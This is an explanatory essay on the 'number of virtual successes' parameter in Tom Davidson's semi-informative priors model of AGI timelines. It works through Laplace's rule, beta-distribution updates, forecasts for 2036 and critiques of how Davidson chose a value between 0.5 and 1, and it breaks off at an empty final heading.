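# The number of virtual successes in Tom Davidson's semi-informative priors model of AGI timelines

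## The forecasting model and its four inputs

The number of virtual successes is a setting in a statistical model that forecasts when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. The model comes from Tom Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), a report for the American funder Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Davidson defines AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money than the human would cost. His model treats each year of AI research as one attempt to build such programs, and every year so far as a failure.

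Failures should make a forecaster more pessimistic about the next attempt, by an amount that depends on how firmly the forecaster held the original estimate. Fifty years of failure give a forecaster little reason to lower a yearly estimate of 1 in 100 if it was based on dozens of close precedents, but much more reason if it was a rough guess. The model therefore includes an input for this firmness, the number of virtual successes (v), as well as one for the estimate itself. The higher v is, the less each failed year lowers the estimate.

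Davidson asks what probability someone with very little information about AI should give, in 2021, to AGI arriving by the end of 2036. He imagines a person who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop that most histories take as the start of AI research. Once a year this person learns how many researchers worked on AI, how much computation they used, and whether anyone has built AGI yet, but not what AI systems can do or what experts expect. This person's probability is a starting point that evidence about actual AI systems can raise or lower. Davidson chose 2036 to make his forecast easy to compare with one from Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's chief executive, who in 2016 put the chance of "transformative" AI within twenty years above 10%.

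### Laplace's rule of succession

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace studied a similar problem. He asked how likely it is that the sun will rise tomorrow if all you know about the universe is that the sun has risen every day so far. Three sunrises in three days would not justify certainty about a fourth, so the probability cannot simply be the share of past days with a sunrise. Laplace assumed that the sun has a fixed but unknown probability p of rising each day, and that before the first day every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Updating these beliefs by Bayes' rule gives the rule of succession: after s successes in t trials, the next trial succeeds with probability (s + 1)/(t + 2).

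Laplace took the Earth to be 5,000 years old, or 1,826,213 sunrises, and calculated the chance of no sunrise tomorrow as 1 in 1,826,215. Rathmanner and Hutter's *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) recounts that many critics found this figure absurd and rejected the rule. They ignored Laplace's explanation that the figure was for someone who knew only the number of past sunrises, and that anyone who understands why the sun rises should be far more confident that it will rise again. Davidson deliberately gives his isolated forecaster only a count to go on.

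The rule gives the share of past days that had a sunrise, after adding two imaginary days, one with a sunrise and one without. Davidson calls these virtual observations, one a virtual success and the other a virtual failure. The reason for adding them, according to Epoch AI's guide to his report, *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), is that knowing both outcomes are possible is much like having already seen one of each.

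With AGI in place of the sunrise there are no successes to count, and 64 failures from 1957 to the end of 2020. So n = 64, and E(p), the current estimate of p and hence the probability that the next year succeeds, is 1/66, or 1.5%. Getting to 2036 takes m = 16 more trials. The chance that all of them fail is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81, in which nearly everything cancels to leave 65/81. The remaining 16/81, about 20%, is the probability of AGI by 2036. (Davidson's own chain runs one factor longer, to 81/82; the rounded result is the same.)

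### The trouble with starting at one half

Davidson does this calculation to reject it. One virtual success in two virtual observations sets E(p) at one half before any research has happened. Someone applying the rule at Dartmouth in 1956 would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within the first year and a 91% chance within ten. People could have known then that ambitious research projects hardly ever succeed in their first year. The rule's early overconfidence also inflates the 2036 estimate, because in Laplace's version the only reason to doubt that AGI will arrive next year is the run of failures. Ambitious projects usually take a long time, and including this second reason for doubt must lower the 20% estimate.

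The early predictions also depend on the length of a trial, which should not affect them. The chance of AGI in the first ten years is 83% with two-year trials and 99% with monthly trials, because the rule gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first trial, however short that trial is.

Some readers defended Laplace in the comments on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, the Effective Altruism Forum post that announced the work. Davidson agreed that optimism before Dartmouth was a reason for a fairly high starting probability, and that the length of a trial matters little after many years of failure. He still thought a starting probability of 50% was far too high. Even the best examples of quick, dramatic technical progress he could list took more than fifty years on average, and the list leaves out all the projects that failed.

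Davidson's other reply is harder to answer. A forecaster can divide their confidence between Laplace's rule and a more cautious one, a weighting Davidson calls a hyperprior, and then update it on the record. The probability of 64 straight failures is 1/65 under Laplace's rule, but 299/363, or 82%, under a rule that starts at a probability of 1/300 with one virtual success. A forecaster who began with equal confidence in both would have less than 2% left on Laplace's rule by the end of 2020 (writer's calculation).

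### Four inputs

Laplace's calculation contains four choices, and Davidson makes each of them an input for the forecaster to set.

The regime start-time is the date from which failures count. We should learn very little from earlier failures about the chances of success after that date. Davidson mostly uses 1956, but he also tries 1945, for the first digital computer, and 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to a human brain's first became affordable. The trial definition sets what counts as one attempt, which by default is a calendar year of research.

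The first-trial probability, 1/N, is the value of E(p) before any trial has been observed. In Laplace's rule, N = 2. Choosing 1/N together with the trial definition keeps the forecast from depending on the length of a trial. Suppose a forecaster gives the first twenty years of effort a 10% chance of success. With one virtual success, the first-trial probability is then 1/181 for yearly trials and 1/2,161 for monthly ones, and both give a 6.2% probability of AGI by 2036 (writer's calculation).

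The fourth input is v, the number of virtual successes. Together, v and N describe an imaginary track record of vN virtual observations, v of which are successes. Davidson's central choice for calendar years, N = 300 and v = 1, means one virtual success and 299 virtual failures. Adding the 64 real failures changes E(p) to 1/364, and the same cancellation as before gives a forecast of 16/379, or 4.2%, for 2036. In general, E(p) after n failures is 1/(N + n/v), and Davidson prefers a v between 0.5 and 1.

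v need not be a whole number, because the imaginary record is a way of describing a beta distribution, one of a family of probability distributions over numbers between 0 and 1. Here the distribution expresses uncertainty about p. The family includes Laplace's uniform distribution and another standard choice, the Jeffreys prior. Ollivier (2015) notes in *Laplace's rule of succession in information geometry* that the Jeffreys prior corresponds to adding one half to each count instead of one. In Davidson's terms, that means v = 0.5 with N still at 2. This still implies an 82% chance of AGI in the first ten years, so the forecaster has to raise N to remove the early overconfidence.

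### Choosing the first-trial probability

To choose N, Davidson asked what starting probability would suit other undertakings that resemble AGI research. The reference class he trusts most is ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is openly trying to build. He lists eleven past successes, with a median completion time of 75 years. From this class he draws a conservative estimate of 1/300, which means a 25% chance of success in the first hundred years, and an optimistic one of 1/50. Two other classes give upper limits. Technologies that transformed work and society have been rare enough to suggest a value below 1/130, and applying the same reasoning to every such technology under development in 2020 would predict too many breakthroughs unless the value is below about 1/100. He considers notable mathematical conjectures, which are resolved at a rate of about 1 in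 170 per year, the least informative comparison. He settled on 1/300, within a range of 1/1000 to 1/100, but called all of these arguments fairly weak and said others could reasonably differ by a factor of three or more. On the forum he also admitted that knowing AGI had not arrived may have influenced his range. If so, the range is too low, because the model then counts the same failures twice.

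### Trials that track effort

If each calendar year is one trial, 1960 and 2020 count equally, although far more people and machines were working on AI in 2020. Davidson therefore also defines trials in terms of researcher-years and compute. A researcher-year trial is a 1% increase in the field's cumulative researcher-years. A compute trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount of computation anyone has used to develop an AI system. He uses percentages because he is unsure even of the order of magnitude of effort that AGI requires. If each trial were a fixed amount, exponential growth in inputs would concentrate most of the probability in a period of about twenty years.

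The forecast changes when trials are defined by researcher-years instead of calendar years. Davidson sets the first-trial probability so that both definitions give the same forecast for a field growing at 4.3% a year, the long-run average for American research. He puts the growth of AI research at about 11%, so each calendar year counts as roughly 2.5 ordinary ones. That turns 64 failures into 160 and the 16 years to 2036 into 40, which gives a forecast of 40/499, or 8% (writer's calculation). Davidson's own figure is 7.9%.

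For compute trials, Davidson starts from the computation one dollar bought in 1956. By 2020 the price of computation had fallen by eleven orders of magnitude, and OpenAI had spent about $4.6 million on computation to train its language model GPT-3. Together, these changes increased the computation used by between seventeen and eighteen orders of magnitude, or about 4,100 trials (writer's calculation). The central forecast on this definition is 15%, partly because Davidson here gives half the weight to a late regime start-time, which excludes most of the failures.

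### The forecast of 2021

Davidson combined the different definitions of a trial using a hyperprior. In the central case, he put 30% of the initial weight on each definition and 10% on AGI being impossible, then updated the weights according to how well each had predicted the failures up to 2020. This gives a probability of about 8% for AGI by 2036. Cautious choices throughout lower it to 1%, and aggressive ones raise it to 18%.

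These figures date from 2021 and use no evidence about what AI systems could do then. Davidson calculated that a reader who could also rule out AGI through 2025 should lower the 8% to 4.6%. Forecasts that use evidence about AI progress have since moved toward earlier dates. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, report that prediction markets and models based on trends in computation now have central estimates in the 2030s, and that the latest large survey of experts has a median of 2047. Davidson's central inputs give only a 20% probability of AGI by 2100.

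### Earlier uses of imaginary observations

Davidson credits the idea of virtual observations to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's *The Logical Foundations of Probability*. With v = 1, Davidson's framework is mathematically equivalent to Carnap's c* rule, and the first-trial probability corresponds to what Carnap called logical width, the fraction of possibilities in which a proposition is true.

The statistician I. J. Good proposed a similar idea in 1950, which he called the "device of imaginary observations". Polson and Sokolov (2026), in *Synthetic Priors*, restate it as the principle that any prior belief should be interpretable as the result of a hypothetical past experiment. One should therefore choose a prior by asking how many imaginary trials, with what results, would justify believing something this strongly. In one of their examples, a researcher thinks that about 10% of patients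 will respond to a placebo, and is as confident of this as she would be after ten observations. She represents this belief as one imaginary success and nine imaginary failures, which in Davidson's symbols is N = 10 and v = 1.

Davidson names Bernardo and Smith (1994), Raman (2000) and Huttegger (2017) as earlier work that replaced Laplace's uniform distribution with the broader beta family. In 2013, Fallenstein and Mennen applied Laplace's rule to AGI forecasting as one argument for a closely related power-law distribution. Davidson found no earlier work that treated the regime start-time and the trial definition as adjustable inputs. Polson and Sokolov measure the firmness of a belief by the total number of imaginary trials, which is vN in Davidson's notation, while Davidson counts only the imaginary successes.

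## How the number controls the response to failure

### Deriving the update

A beta distribution has two settings, which in Davidson's model are the numbers of virtual successes and virtual failures. There are vN virtual observations in all, so v of them are successes and v(N − 1) are failures. Before any research has happened, the forecaster gives each possible value of p a weight proportional to

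p^(v − 1) × (1 − p)^(v(N − 1) − 1).

The average of p under these weights is the share of successes among the virtual observations, v/(vN), or 1/N.

Now suppose a year passes without AGI. If the true yearly chance is p, the probability of such a year was 1 − p, and Bayes' rule multiplies the weight on each value of p by that amount. This adds one to the second exponent and leaves everything else alone, so the result is another beta distribution with one more failure in it. After n failures there are still v successes, now out of vN + n observations, and

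E(p) = v/(vN + n) = 1/(N + n/v).

The second form is easier to think with. Davidson treats the inverse of E(p) as an estimate of how difficult AGI is. The inverse starts at N, and each failure adds 1/v to it, which is 1 if v = 1, 2 if v = 0.5, and 0.1 if v = 10. After vN failures the inverse has doubled, so E(p) has halved. With N = 300, that takes 300 years if v = 1 and 150 years if v = 0.5. The next halving takes twice as long, because the inverse must rise from 2N to 4N at the same rate per failure.

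Failures do not change v. After n failures, a person has the same distribution as someone who has seen no failures and starts with the same v but with N + n/v in place of N. In Davidson's example, two people both use v = 1. One started at 1/10 and has seen ten failures, while the other started at 1/20 and has seen none. They agree about the next trial and will continue to agree whatever happens. Similarly, someone who started in 1956 with N = 300 and v = 1 is, after 64 failures, in the same position as someone starting in 2021 with N = 364. With v = 0.5, the person starting in 2021 would need N = 428.

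### The forecast for 2036, year by year

With v = 1, the yearly chance of AGI falls from 1/364 in 2021 to 1/379 in 2036. The same cancellation as before gives the forecast of 4.2%. For any N, the chance that all m further trials fail is (N + n − 1)/(N + n + m − 1).

With v = 0.5, the chance of success in 2021 is 1/428, and the denominator rises by 2 each year to 458. The chance of sixteen failures in a row is 427/428 × 429/430 × … × 457/458 ≈ 0.9645, so the forecast is 3.6%.

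Nearly all of the difference between 4.2% and 3.6% comes from the 64 failures already observed. If the forecaster used the 2021 chance for all sixteen years, without updating on further failures, the forecasts would be 4.3% and 3.7% (writer's calculation).

### What a high or low value expresses

The standard deviation of p measures the confidence implied by v. For a large N, it is close to the average of p divided by the square root of v (writer's calculation). The typical error is therefore about as large as the estimate when v = 1 and about a tenth of the estimate when v = 100.

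Lowering v makes both very small and very large values of p more likely. Suppose N = 300. The probability that AGI is more than ten times harder than N implies, with p below 1/3,000, is less than one in a million with v = 10, 9% with v = 1, 25% with v = 0.5 and 66% with v = 0.1. The probability that p is above 1/30 is about 1 in 25,000 with v = 1 and about 2% with v = 0.1 (writer's calculations).

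That 2% explains why failure lowers the estimate so much when v is low. It supplies about two-fifths of the initial estimate of 1/300 (writer's calculation), because even a small chance that AGI is very easy raises the average considerably. A few decades without AGI nearly eliminate that chance, leaving mostly the possibility that AGI is extremely hard. Davidson describes a forecaster with a low v as someone who starts out thinking AGI is either easy or very hard, then learns that it is not easy.

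v keeps the same meaning when the length of a trial changes. If each year becomes twelve monthly trials, N and n both become about twelve times larger, so the inverse of E(p) goes from N + n/v to about 12(N + n/v). With v unchanged, the monthly chance is about a twelfth of the yearly one, both at the start and after any number of years. The total number of virtual observations, by contrast, becomes about twelve times larger.

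### The limiting cases

As v grows without bound, n/v approaches zero, and in the limit E(p) stays at 1/N however many failures occur. The forecaster is then certain of the yearly chance, and the waiting time follows a geometric distribution, as it does when waiting for a six on a fair die. With N = 300, the forecast for 2036 is 5.2%, the highest that any v can give for that N. Davidson rejects this limit because 1/300 may be a sensible yearly chance at first, but not after 10,000 years of failed effort.

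As v approaches zero with N fixed, the prior puts a weight of 1/N near p = 1 and the rest near p = 0. One failure rules out the first possibility. With v = 0.001 and N = 300, a single failed year lowers the estimate from 1/300 to 1/1,300, and 64 failures lower it to 1/64,300. The Haldane prior, which has no virtual observations, gives zero probability that AGI will ever arrive after one failed year. This amounts to using the share of past trials that succeeded as the estimate, a method Davidson attributes to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach.

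The Jeffreys prior, v = 0.5 with N = 2, falls between that and Laplace's rule. After 64 failures, it gives a probability of 1/130 for the next year, compared with 1/66 under Laplace's rule, and 10.5% by 2036, compared with 20% (writer's calculation). Halving v nearly halves the forecast here because N is so small that the estimate depends almost entirely on the failures. At N = 300, the estimate still depends mostly on the starting probability, so the same change in v lowers the forecast only from 4.2% to 3.6%.

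### How long the wait could be

E(p) is the chance that the next trial succeeds once all the earlier ones have failed. One can also ask, standing in 1956, how likely it is that the first success will come at trial n. That probability falls faster than E(p), because AGI may already have arrived by then. With v = 1 it is

(N − 1)/((N + n − 2)(N + n − 1)).

Suppose the model uses one virtual success and a first-trial probability of 1/N. Judged before any trials take place, the probability that AGI is first built on a given trial falls to about a quarter of its starting value after N trials. It halves once because N failures would halve the estimated chance of success per trial, and again because there is about a 50% chance that AGI has already been built by then.

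For other values of v, the chance of n straight failures is approximately (1 + n/(vN))^(−v). Once n is much larger than vN, this chance shrinks in proportion to 1/n^v and the chance of success on the next trial is roughly v/n, so the probability that the first success comes at trial n falls as 1/n^(1 + v). This power-law tail is far heavier than the tail of a geometric distribution, which shrinks by a constant factor with every trial.

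A low v therefore makes the first success less likely to come in the early years and more likely to come in the late ones. With N = 300, the probability that the first success comes in a given year is lower for v = 0.5 than for v = 1 from year 2 until roughly year 1,570, and higher from then on (writer's calculation). The table gives the chance that AGI has still not arrived a given number of years after 1956, for N = 300 (writer's calculations).

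| Years of effort | v = 0.5 | v = 1 | v = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 71% | 67% | 64% |
| 300 | 58% | 50% | 44% |
| 1,200 | 33% | 20% | 11% |
| 10,000 | 12% | 2.9% | 0.32% |
| 150,000 | 3.2% | 0.20% | 0.0016% |
| 1,200,000 | 1.1% | 0.025% | 0.000025% |

Davidson prints a similar table for v = 0.5 and v = 1. His entries for v = 1 are a tenth of the correct values from 150,000 years onwards. At 150,000 years he gives 0.02%, but the formula gives 299/150,299, or 0.20%. The error doesn't affect his forecasts, but it makes the tail for v = 1 look thinner than it is.

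If v is 1 or less, the expected wait is infinite. When v is above 1, the average number of trials to the first success is (vN − 1)/(v − 1). This is 599 years for v = 2 and N = 300, and it grows without limit as v falls toward 1 (writer's calculation). The median stays finite, at 299 years for v = 1 and 448 for v = 0.5.

The number of virtual successes, v, affects a common rule of thumb that something which has lasted Y years will probably last about Y more. If "probably" refers to the median, the rule holds for v = 1 once Y is much larger than N. Davidson suggests replacing Y more years with 2Y when v = 0.5, but 2Y is the inverse of the chance of success in the next year. The median further wait is 3Y, and the average is infinite (writer's calculation).

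After many failures, the chance of success before total effort doubles approaches a constant, which is 50% for v = 1 and 29% for v = 0.5. Under a Pareto distribution, this chance is constant from the start. Davidson considers that unreasonable because success in the second year, after one failed year, would be as likely as success in the next thirty years after thirty failed years. With his central inputs, the chance instead rises from 0.3% after one failed year to 8% after thirty and 48% after three thousand (writer's calculation).

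A forecaster who is unsure which v to use ends up with the heavier tail. Suppose they put 10% of their weight on v = 0.5 and 90% on v = 1, with N = 300 for both. If AGI has still not arrived after 1.2 million years, more than four-fifths of the weight will be on v = 0.5 (writer's calculation). The definition of a trial can affect the tail even more than v does. If trials are based on researcher-years and the number of researchers stops growing in 2100, new trials become steadily rarer, and Davidson finds that roughly 40% of the probability can lie beyond a million years.

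### Lomax and Yule–Simon

At the end of his discussion of the model's generality, Davidson lists eleven distributions that he thinks the model cannot approximate and that others might want to try. At least two of them, the Lomax and the Yule–Simon, are versions of his model (writer's derivation).

Under the Lomax distribution, the probability that the wait exceeds t is (1 + t/λ)^(−α), where α and λ are parameters. The approximation used above is this formula with α = v and λ = vN, and it becomes exact as the trials become shorter. For v = 1, the formula is exact even with yearly trials if λ = N − 1. The generalised Pareto distribution, also on the list, is a Lomax distribution whenever it starts at zero and has a power-law tail.

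The Yule–Simon distribution describes the wait for a first success when the prior on p has exactly one virtual failure. Since there are v(N − 1) virtual failures, N must equal 1 + 1/v. Laplace's rule is the case v = 1. The Yule–Simon has no separate setting for the first-trial probability, so a first-trial probability of 1/300 would require v = 1/299, and the first failure would then roughly halve the estimate. Because these distributions are special cases of the family Davidson already uses, trying them would not test whether his results depend on that choice of family.

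### The chance can only fall

The inverse of E(p) rises with every failure, whatever the value of v. In the model, the probability that AGI arrives in a given year, if it has not arrived before, is therefore highest in 1957 and falls slightly each year after. This is hard to believe, because in 1957 the field had a handful of researchers and very little computing power, and most inventions have prerequisites that take time to put in place. Davidson agrees that AGI was more likely in 1970 than in 1957.

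One of Davidson's replies is to start counting failures later. Someone who thinks AGI had no chance in the first ten years can move the regime start-time to 1966. With N = 300 and v = 1, this removes ten failures and raises the 2036 forecast only from 4.2% to 4.3% (writer's calculation). But as Davidson concedes, the real chance would have risen gradually rather than jumping from zero to 1/300 in 1966. It could have kept rising for decades.

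His better reply is to build a model, which he calls the conjunctive model, in which the yearly chance of AGI rises. AGI requires several independent achievements, such as automating driving, teaching and consulting. Each has its own beta distribution, and AGI arrives when the last one is complete. Suppose there are two achievements, each with v = 1 and a first-trial probability of 1/100. The chance that both are complete after 100 years is (100/199)², or 25%, the same as in the ordinary model with N = 300. But the yearly chance of AGI is 1 in 10,000 in 1957 and about 1 in 530 in 1970. It overtakes the yearly chance in the ordinary model in the late 1980s and keeps rising until about seventy years of effort have passed (writer's calculations).

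The forecast for 2036 is 5.4% with two achievements and about 7% with a hundred, against 4.2% in the ordinary model. It rises because the 25% probability for the first century is held fixed, so a lower probability in the early decades means a higher one later. Davidson also simulated a sequential model, in which the steps must be completed in order, with at most one per trial. The early chances stay low for longer, but after about fifty years the yearly chance is again within a factor of two of the ordinary model's. In these models, the number of virtual successes still controls how much failure lowers the forecast. Using v = 0.5 for both achievements, and raising their first-trial probabilities to keep the 25%, lowers the forecast from 5.4% to about 4.5% (writer's calculation).

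The agreement within a factor of two depends on two assumptions, and a sceptic could reject either. The first is that Davidson's isolated forecaster doesn't know how many steps are left. The model uses only one fact from the record, that AGI has not yet been achieved, so a single step might remain. If the forecaster knew that three independent achievements were still missing after 64 years, the forecast would be under 1%, even with Laplace's generous starting probability of one half for each.

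The other assumption is that the chance of success in the first hundred years stays fixed. Davidson mentions the alternative of starting from N = 1,000, supposing that a hundred achievements are needed, and fixing the chance of success in the first five hundred years instead. The 2036 forecast then drops from 1.5% to 0.1%, a factor of fifteen (writer's calculation). He thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident in this view, which all but rules out AGI within a century of effort, but he gives it some weight by increasing the weight on AGI being impossible. That seems a fair judgement about AGI, but it means that the factor of two comes partly from his views about the first century, not only from the mathematics.

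Davidson's most general reply is that the resulting distribution over waiting times matters, not the story of repeated trials. He expects any reasonable alternative distribution to change the 2036 forecast by less than a factor of two, provided the forecaster's views about the initial difficulty, the response to failure and the growth of research stay the same. In partial support, he considers a distribution in which every year has the same probability as seen from 1956. For first-trial probabilities of 1/300 and 1/100, he reports 2036 forecasts of 5.3% and 16%, slightly above the geometric distribution's 5.2% and 15%. But these are the probabilities of the years 2021 to 2036 as seen from 1956. Given that AGI had not arrived by the end of 2020, they become 16/236 and 16/36, or 6.8% and 44% (writer's calculation).

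At 1/300 the reply still holds, since 6.8% is less than twice 4.2%. At 1/100 it fails by a wide margin, because the ordinary forecast is 8.9%. But Davidson has a reason to set that case aside. A hundred equally likely years starting in 1957 end in 2056, so anyone using this distribution would have to be certain of AGI by then, and Davidson recommends his model only to people who have no such deadline in mind.

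## How Davidson chose a value between 0.5 and 1

### Virtual successes or virtual observations

Davidson could have measured the firmness of a forecaster's belief by the total number of virtual observations, vN, as Polson and Sokolov do. A higher total also makes the estimate fall more slowly. He chose v because it separates the effects of the two inputs. In his formula, the inverse of E(p) after n failures is N + n/v, so N sets the starting difficulty and v alone sets how much each failure adds to it. If the forecaster fixes the total instead, each failure adds N divided by that total, so changing N alters both the starting difficulty and the amount each failure adds.

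His example is a forecaster with 20 virtual observations. With a first-trial probability of 1/2, E(p) falls to 1/3 after ten failures and to 1/4 after twenty, which Davidson regards as a very slow response. With a first-trial probability of 1/500, the same 20 observations give 1/750 after ten failures and 1/1,000 after twenty. (He prints 1/100 for the last figure, which would mean that failure had made AGI more likely.) He finds this response much too fast, because anyone who gives each trial a 1 in 500 chance should expect to see twenty failures. Fixing v at 10 gives the behaviour he wants. The estimate still falls from 1/2 to 1/4 in the one case, but only from 1/500 to 1/502 in the other. (He prints 1/503.)

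The example can also be read another way. With 20 virtual observations, twenty failures halve the estimate whether it started at 1/2 or at 1/500. Someone who measures learning by the proportional fall in E(p) would conclude that the response to failures is constant when vN is fixed. When v is fixed instead, n failures lower the estimate by a fraction n/(vN + n), which shrinks as N grows.

This affects one of Davidson's findings, that v matters less when the first-trial probability is low. After 64 failures, halving v from 1 to 0.5 lowers the next year's chance by 28% if N = 100, by 15% if N = 300 and by 6% if N = 1,000. Halving the number of virtual observations, vN, from 300 to 150 lowers it by 15% at every N (writer's calculations). So the pattern comes from holding v fixed while N varies, and a forecaster who held vN fixed instead would not find it.

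I think it is still better to fix v than the number of virtual observations. v keeps its meaning when the length of a trial changes, and fixing it keeps the typical error in p a constant share of p. Keeping 20 virtual observations at a first-trial probability of 1/500 requires v = 0.04, which implies that AGI is either fairly easy or close to impossible, and few people who lower their first-trial probability mean to claim that.

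Carnap, by contrast, replaced his c* rule in 1952, two years after publishing it, with a family of rules that differ in a parameter λ (vN in Davidson's symbols), the number of observations that the logical width counts as. He wanted rules for trials with several exclusive outcomes, such as the colour of a ball drawn from an urn, where every outcome needs the same λ for the probabilities to add up to one. Davidson's trials have only two outcomes, so he can use v instead, but his v depends on how finely one divides success. If AGI could arrive by either of two exclusive routes, each with v = 1 and the same N, Carnap's rule would give AGI as a whole v = 2 (writer's derivation).

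### The shape of the prior

Davidson plots the distribution over p for several values of v and asks which plots look reasonable. He thinks p is more likely to be below 1/10,000 than between 1/10,000 and 2/10,000, and more generally that the density should rise as p approaches 0. Near 0, the density is roughly proportional to p^(v − 1), so it drops to zero if v is above 1, levels off if v = 1, and grows without limit if v is below 1. To match his view, v must therefore be at most 1. With N = 300, p is about 2.5 times as likely to fall in the lower interval as in the upper one if v = 0.5, 3% more likely if v = 1, and only about a third as likely if v = 2 (writer's calculation).

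Davidson gives this argument only some weight, and it deserves little. It depends on comparing intervals of equal width, but he describes himself as unsure even of the order of magnitude of effort that AGI requires, so it is more natural to compare one factor of ten with the next. On a logarithmic scale, the distribution has a single peak close to p = 1/N for v = 0.5, 1, 2 or 10, and thins out towards zero (writer's derivation). Plotted this way, it gives no reason to stop at 1. Davidson also assigns a separate 10% probability to AGI being impossible, which already covers part of what a high probability density near p = 0 would express.

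### The size of the update

Davidson's main argument is a thought experiment. Suppose you start out giving AGI a 1 in 100 chance per year, then learn that fifty years of research have failed, and later that another fifty have failed too. The table shows what your estimate should be each time for five values of v. The last column shows how likely the first fifty failures were to begin with (writer's calculation).

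| v | E(p) after 50 failures | E(p) after 100 failures | Initial chance of 50 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1/600 | 1/1,100 | 83% |
| 0.5 | 1/200 | 1/300 | 70% |
| 1 | 1/150 | 1/200 | 66% |
| 2 | 1/125 | 1/150 | 64% |
| 10 | 1/105 | 1/110 | 61% |

Davidson finds 1/600 far too low. He argues that fifty failures are not very surprising if the chance is 1 in 100 per year, so they should not cut the estimate to a sixth. Such a cut would make sense for someone who knew in advance that AGI was either very easy or very hard, but his isolated forecaster does not know that. He finds 1/110 too high. If the yearly chance really were 1/100, a century of failure would have a probability of only about 37%, and he thinks an outcome that unlikely should move the estimate further. Only a forecaster who had seen many very similar cases could justify staying so close to 1/100. His footnote here mistakenly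 repeats the explanation for low values of v. He likes the updates for v = 1 best and those for v = 0.5 next, and would be surprised if many readers wanted a value far outside 0.5 to 2.

The last column shows a gap in the reasoning about v = 0.1. Fifty failures are least surprising in the row where they lower the estimate most. When v is that low, much of the estimate comes from a small chance that AGI is easy, and failures remove that chance without being surprising. So failure being unsurprising does not rule out a large update. Davidson's other claim, that we have no grounds for thinking AGI must be either easy or very hard, does rule it out. This claim is plausible, but it is nearly the same as saying that v is not very low.

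Davidson's remaining argument for v = 1 is convenience. If v = 1, the median wait is N − 1 trials. If v = 0.5, he notes, N trials give only a 42% chance of success. He offers this as a tiebreaker, and it can't be more than that, because a value of v that makes the inputs easier to explain is no more likely to be right.

### Reference classes and completion times

Davidson adopted a way to connect v to evidence suggested by the philosophers Alan Hajek and Jeremy Strasser, who reviewed the report. If AGI clearly belongs to one reference class, and the projects in that class are about equally difficult, the forecaster can be confident about p and should use a high v. If AGI could belong to several classes that differ in average difficulty, and the projects within each class also vary in difficulty, v should be low.

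The suggestion explains why Davidson can list eleven completed technologies and still use a v of 1. If all eleven had the same yearly chance of success as AGI, they would count as eleven real successes, and v would be about 11. They count for much less because they differ from one another and from AGI, and because he picked them from technologies that had succeeded.

One could also estimate v from data. Suppose each project in a class has its own constant yearly chance of success, and these chances follow a beta distribution. Then v determines how widely the completion times spread. If v = 1, the time by which three-quarters of the projects have succeeded is about 9 times the time by which one-quarter have. The ratio is more than 60,000 for v = 0.1, 19 for v = 0.5, 6.5 for v = 2, and 5 for v = 10 (writer's calculations). A modest set of projects could rule out v = 0.1, but distinguishing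 v = 2 from v = 10 would take a large set. The set would also have to include unfinished projects, because a list of successes leaves out the longest waits, which makes the spread look too narrow and v too high.

Mathematical conjectures might be the easiest place to start estimating v, since Davidson considers their data the best of his four classes. He uses only their yearly resolution rate of 1 in 170, to help choose N. One could estimate v by checking whether mathematicians resolve old conjectures less often than new ones. With N = 170, they should resolve 170-year-old conjectures at half the rate of new ones if v = 1, and at a third of the rate if v = 0.5 (writer's calculation). The result might not apply to AGI, since Davidson doubts that resolving a conjecture is much like building AGI.

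### Adjusting for a hyperprior

The hyperprior in Davidson's final forecast increases the effect of failure, because each failed year also shifts weight away from the more optimistic versions of the model. To keep the total response to failure the same, the forecaster has to raise v within each version. Davidson estimates the necessary increase at about 0.2, based on a brief check starting from N = 300 and v = 0.5. He nevertheless keeps v at 1 in his central inputs.

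The right increase depends on how much the versions differ. With 90% of the weight on N = 300 and 10% on AGI being impossible, v has to rise from 1 to about 1.3 for 64 failures to lower the estimate as much as they would with v = 1 and no hyperprior, which is close to Davidson's figure. If the forecaster instead gives equal weight to first-trial probabilities of 1/100 and 1/1,000, the two ends of his preferred range, with v = 1 for both, the combined estimate starts at 1/182 and falls to 1/337 after 64 failures. A single version of the model would need v = 0.41 to fall that far. An increase of 0.2 could not offset this effect, because even an infinite v in both versions, which means being certain of p within each, would only make the combined estimate fall as if v were about 1.2 (writer's calculations).

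Uncertainty about N and a low v largely describe the same doubt about how hard AGI is. This makes it possible to check the range of 0.5 to 1 without relying on intuitions about updates. If a forecaster spreads belief about p evenly on a log scale between 1/1,000 and 1/100, that belief is about as spread out, relative to its average, as a beta distribution with v = 2.5. Davidson also says it would be hard to justify a first-trial probability below 1/3,000 or above 1/50, and the same kind of spread between those wider limits corresponds to v = 0.9. To reach v = 0.5, the highest value of p would have to be about 390 times the lowest (writer's calculations). By this test, a value near 1 fits Davidson's stated uncertainty well, 2 is defensible, and 0.5 implies more doubt about p than his limits do.

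### Counting the same evidence twice

Davidson says he sometimes adjusts the inputs until the forecasts also look reasonable, aiming for a "reflective equilibrium" between the two. Forecasters often check a prior this way, and it is harmless unless their sense of what looks reasonable draws on evidence that the model will use later, as it may here. The thought experiment about fifty and a hundred failures is close to the actual record of 64. A reader who rejects 1/105 as too optimistic may be thinking of the decades in which AI research disappointed people, and the model's update on past failures then counts those decades again. Other readers may reject 1/600 because they know how fast AI systems were improving by 2021, which the isolated forecaster is not supposed to know. The first mistake pushes v down and the second pushes it up, so it is hard to say whether the range of 0.5 to 1 is too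 low or too high.

Asking the same question about a project whose outcome the reader doesn't know would reduce the problem. Davidson also suggests choosing the combination of N and v that gives the most plausible chances of AGI in the first fifty and the first hundred years. These two chances are little help in choosing v. If the chance for the first century is 25%, the chance for the first fifty years is 15.2% with v = 0.5 and 14.3% with v = 1, and nobody can judge the chances that precisely. A longer period would work better. With the same 25% for the first century, the chance of success within a thousand years is 40% if v = 0.1, 66% if v = 0.5, 77% if v = 1, 85% if v = 2 and 92% if v = 10 (writer's calculations). Most people have weak intuitions about a thousand years of research, but the record so far can't have shaped them much.

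### The academic reviews

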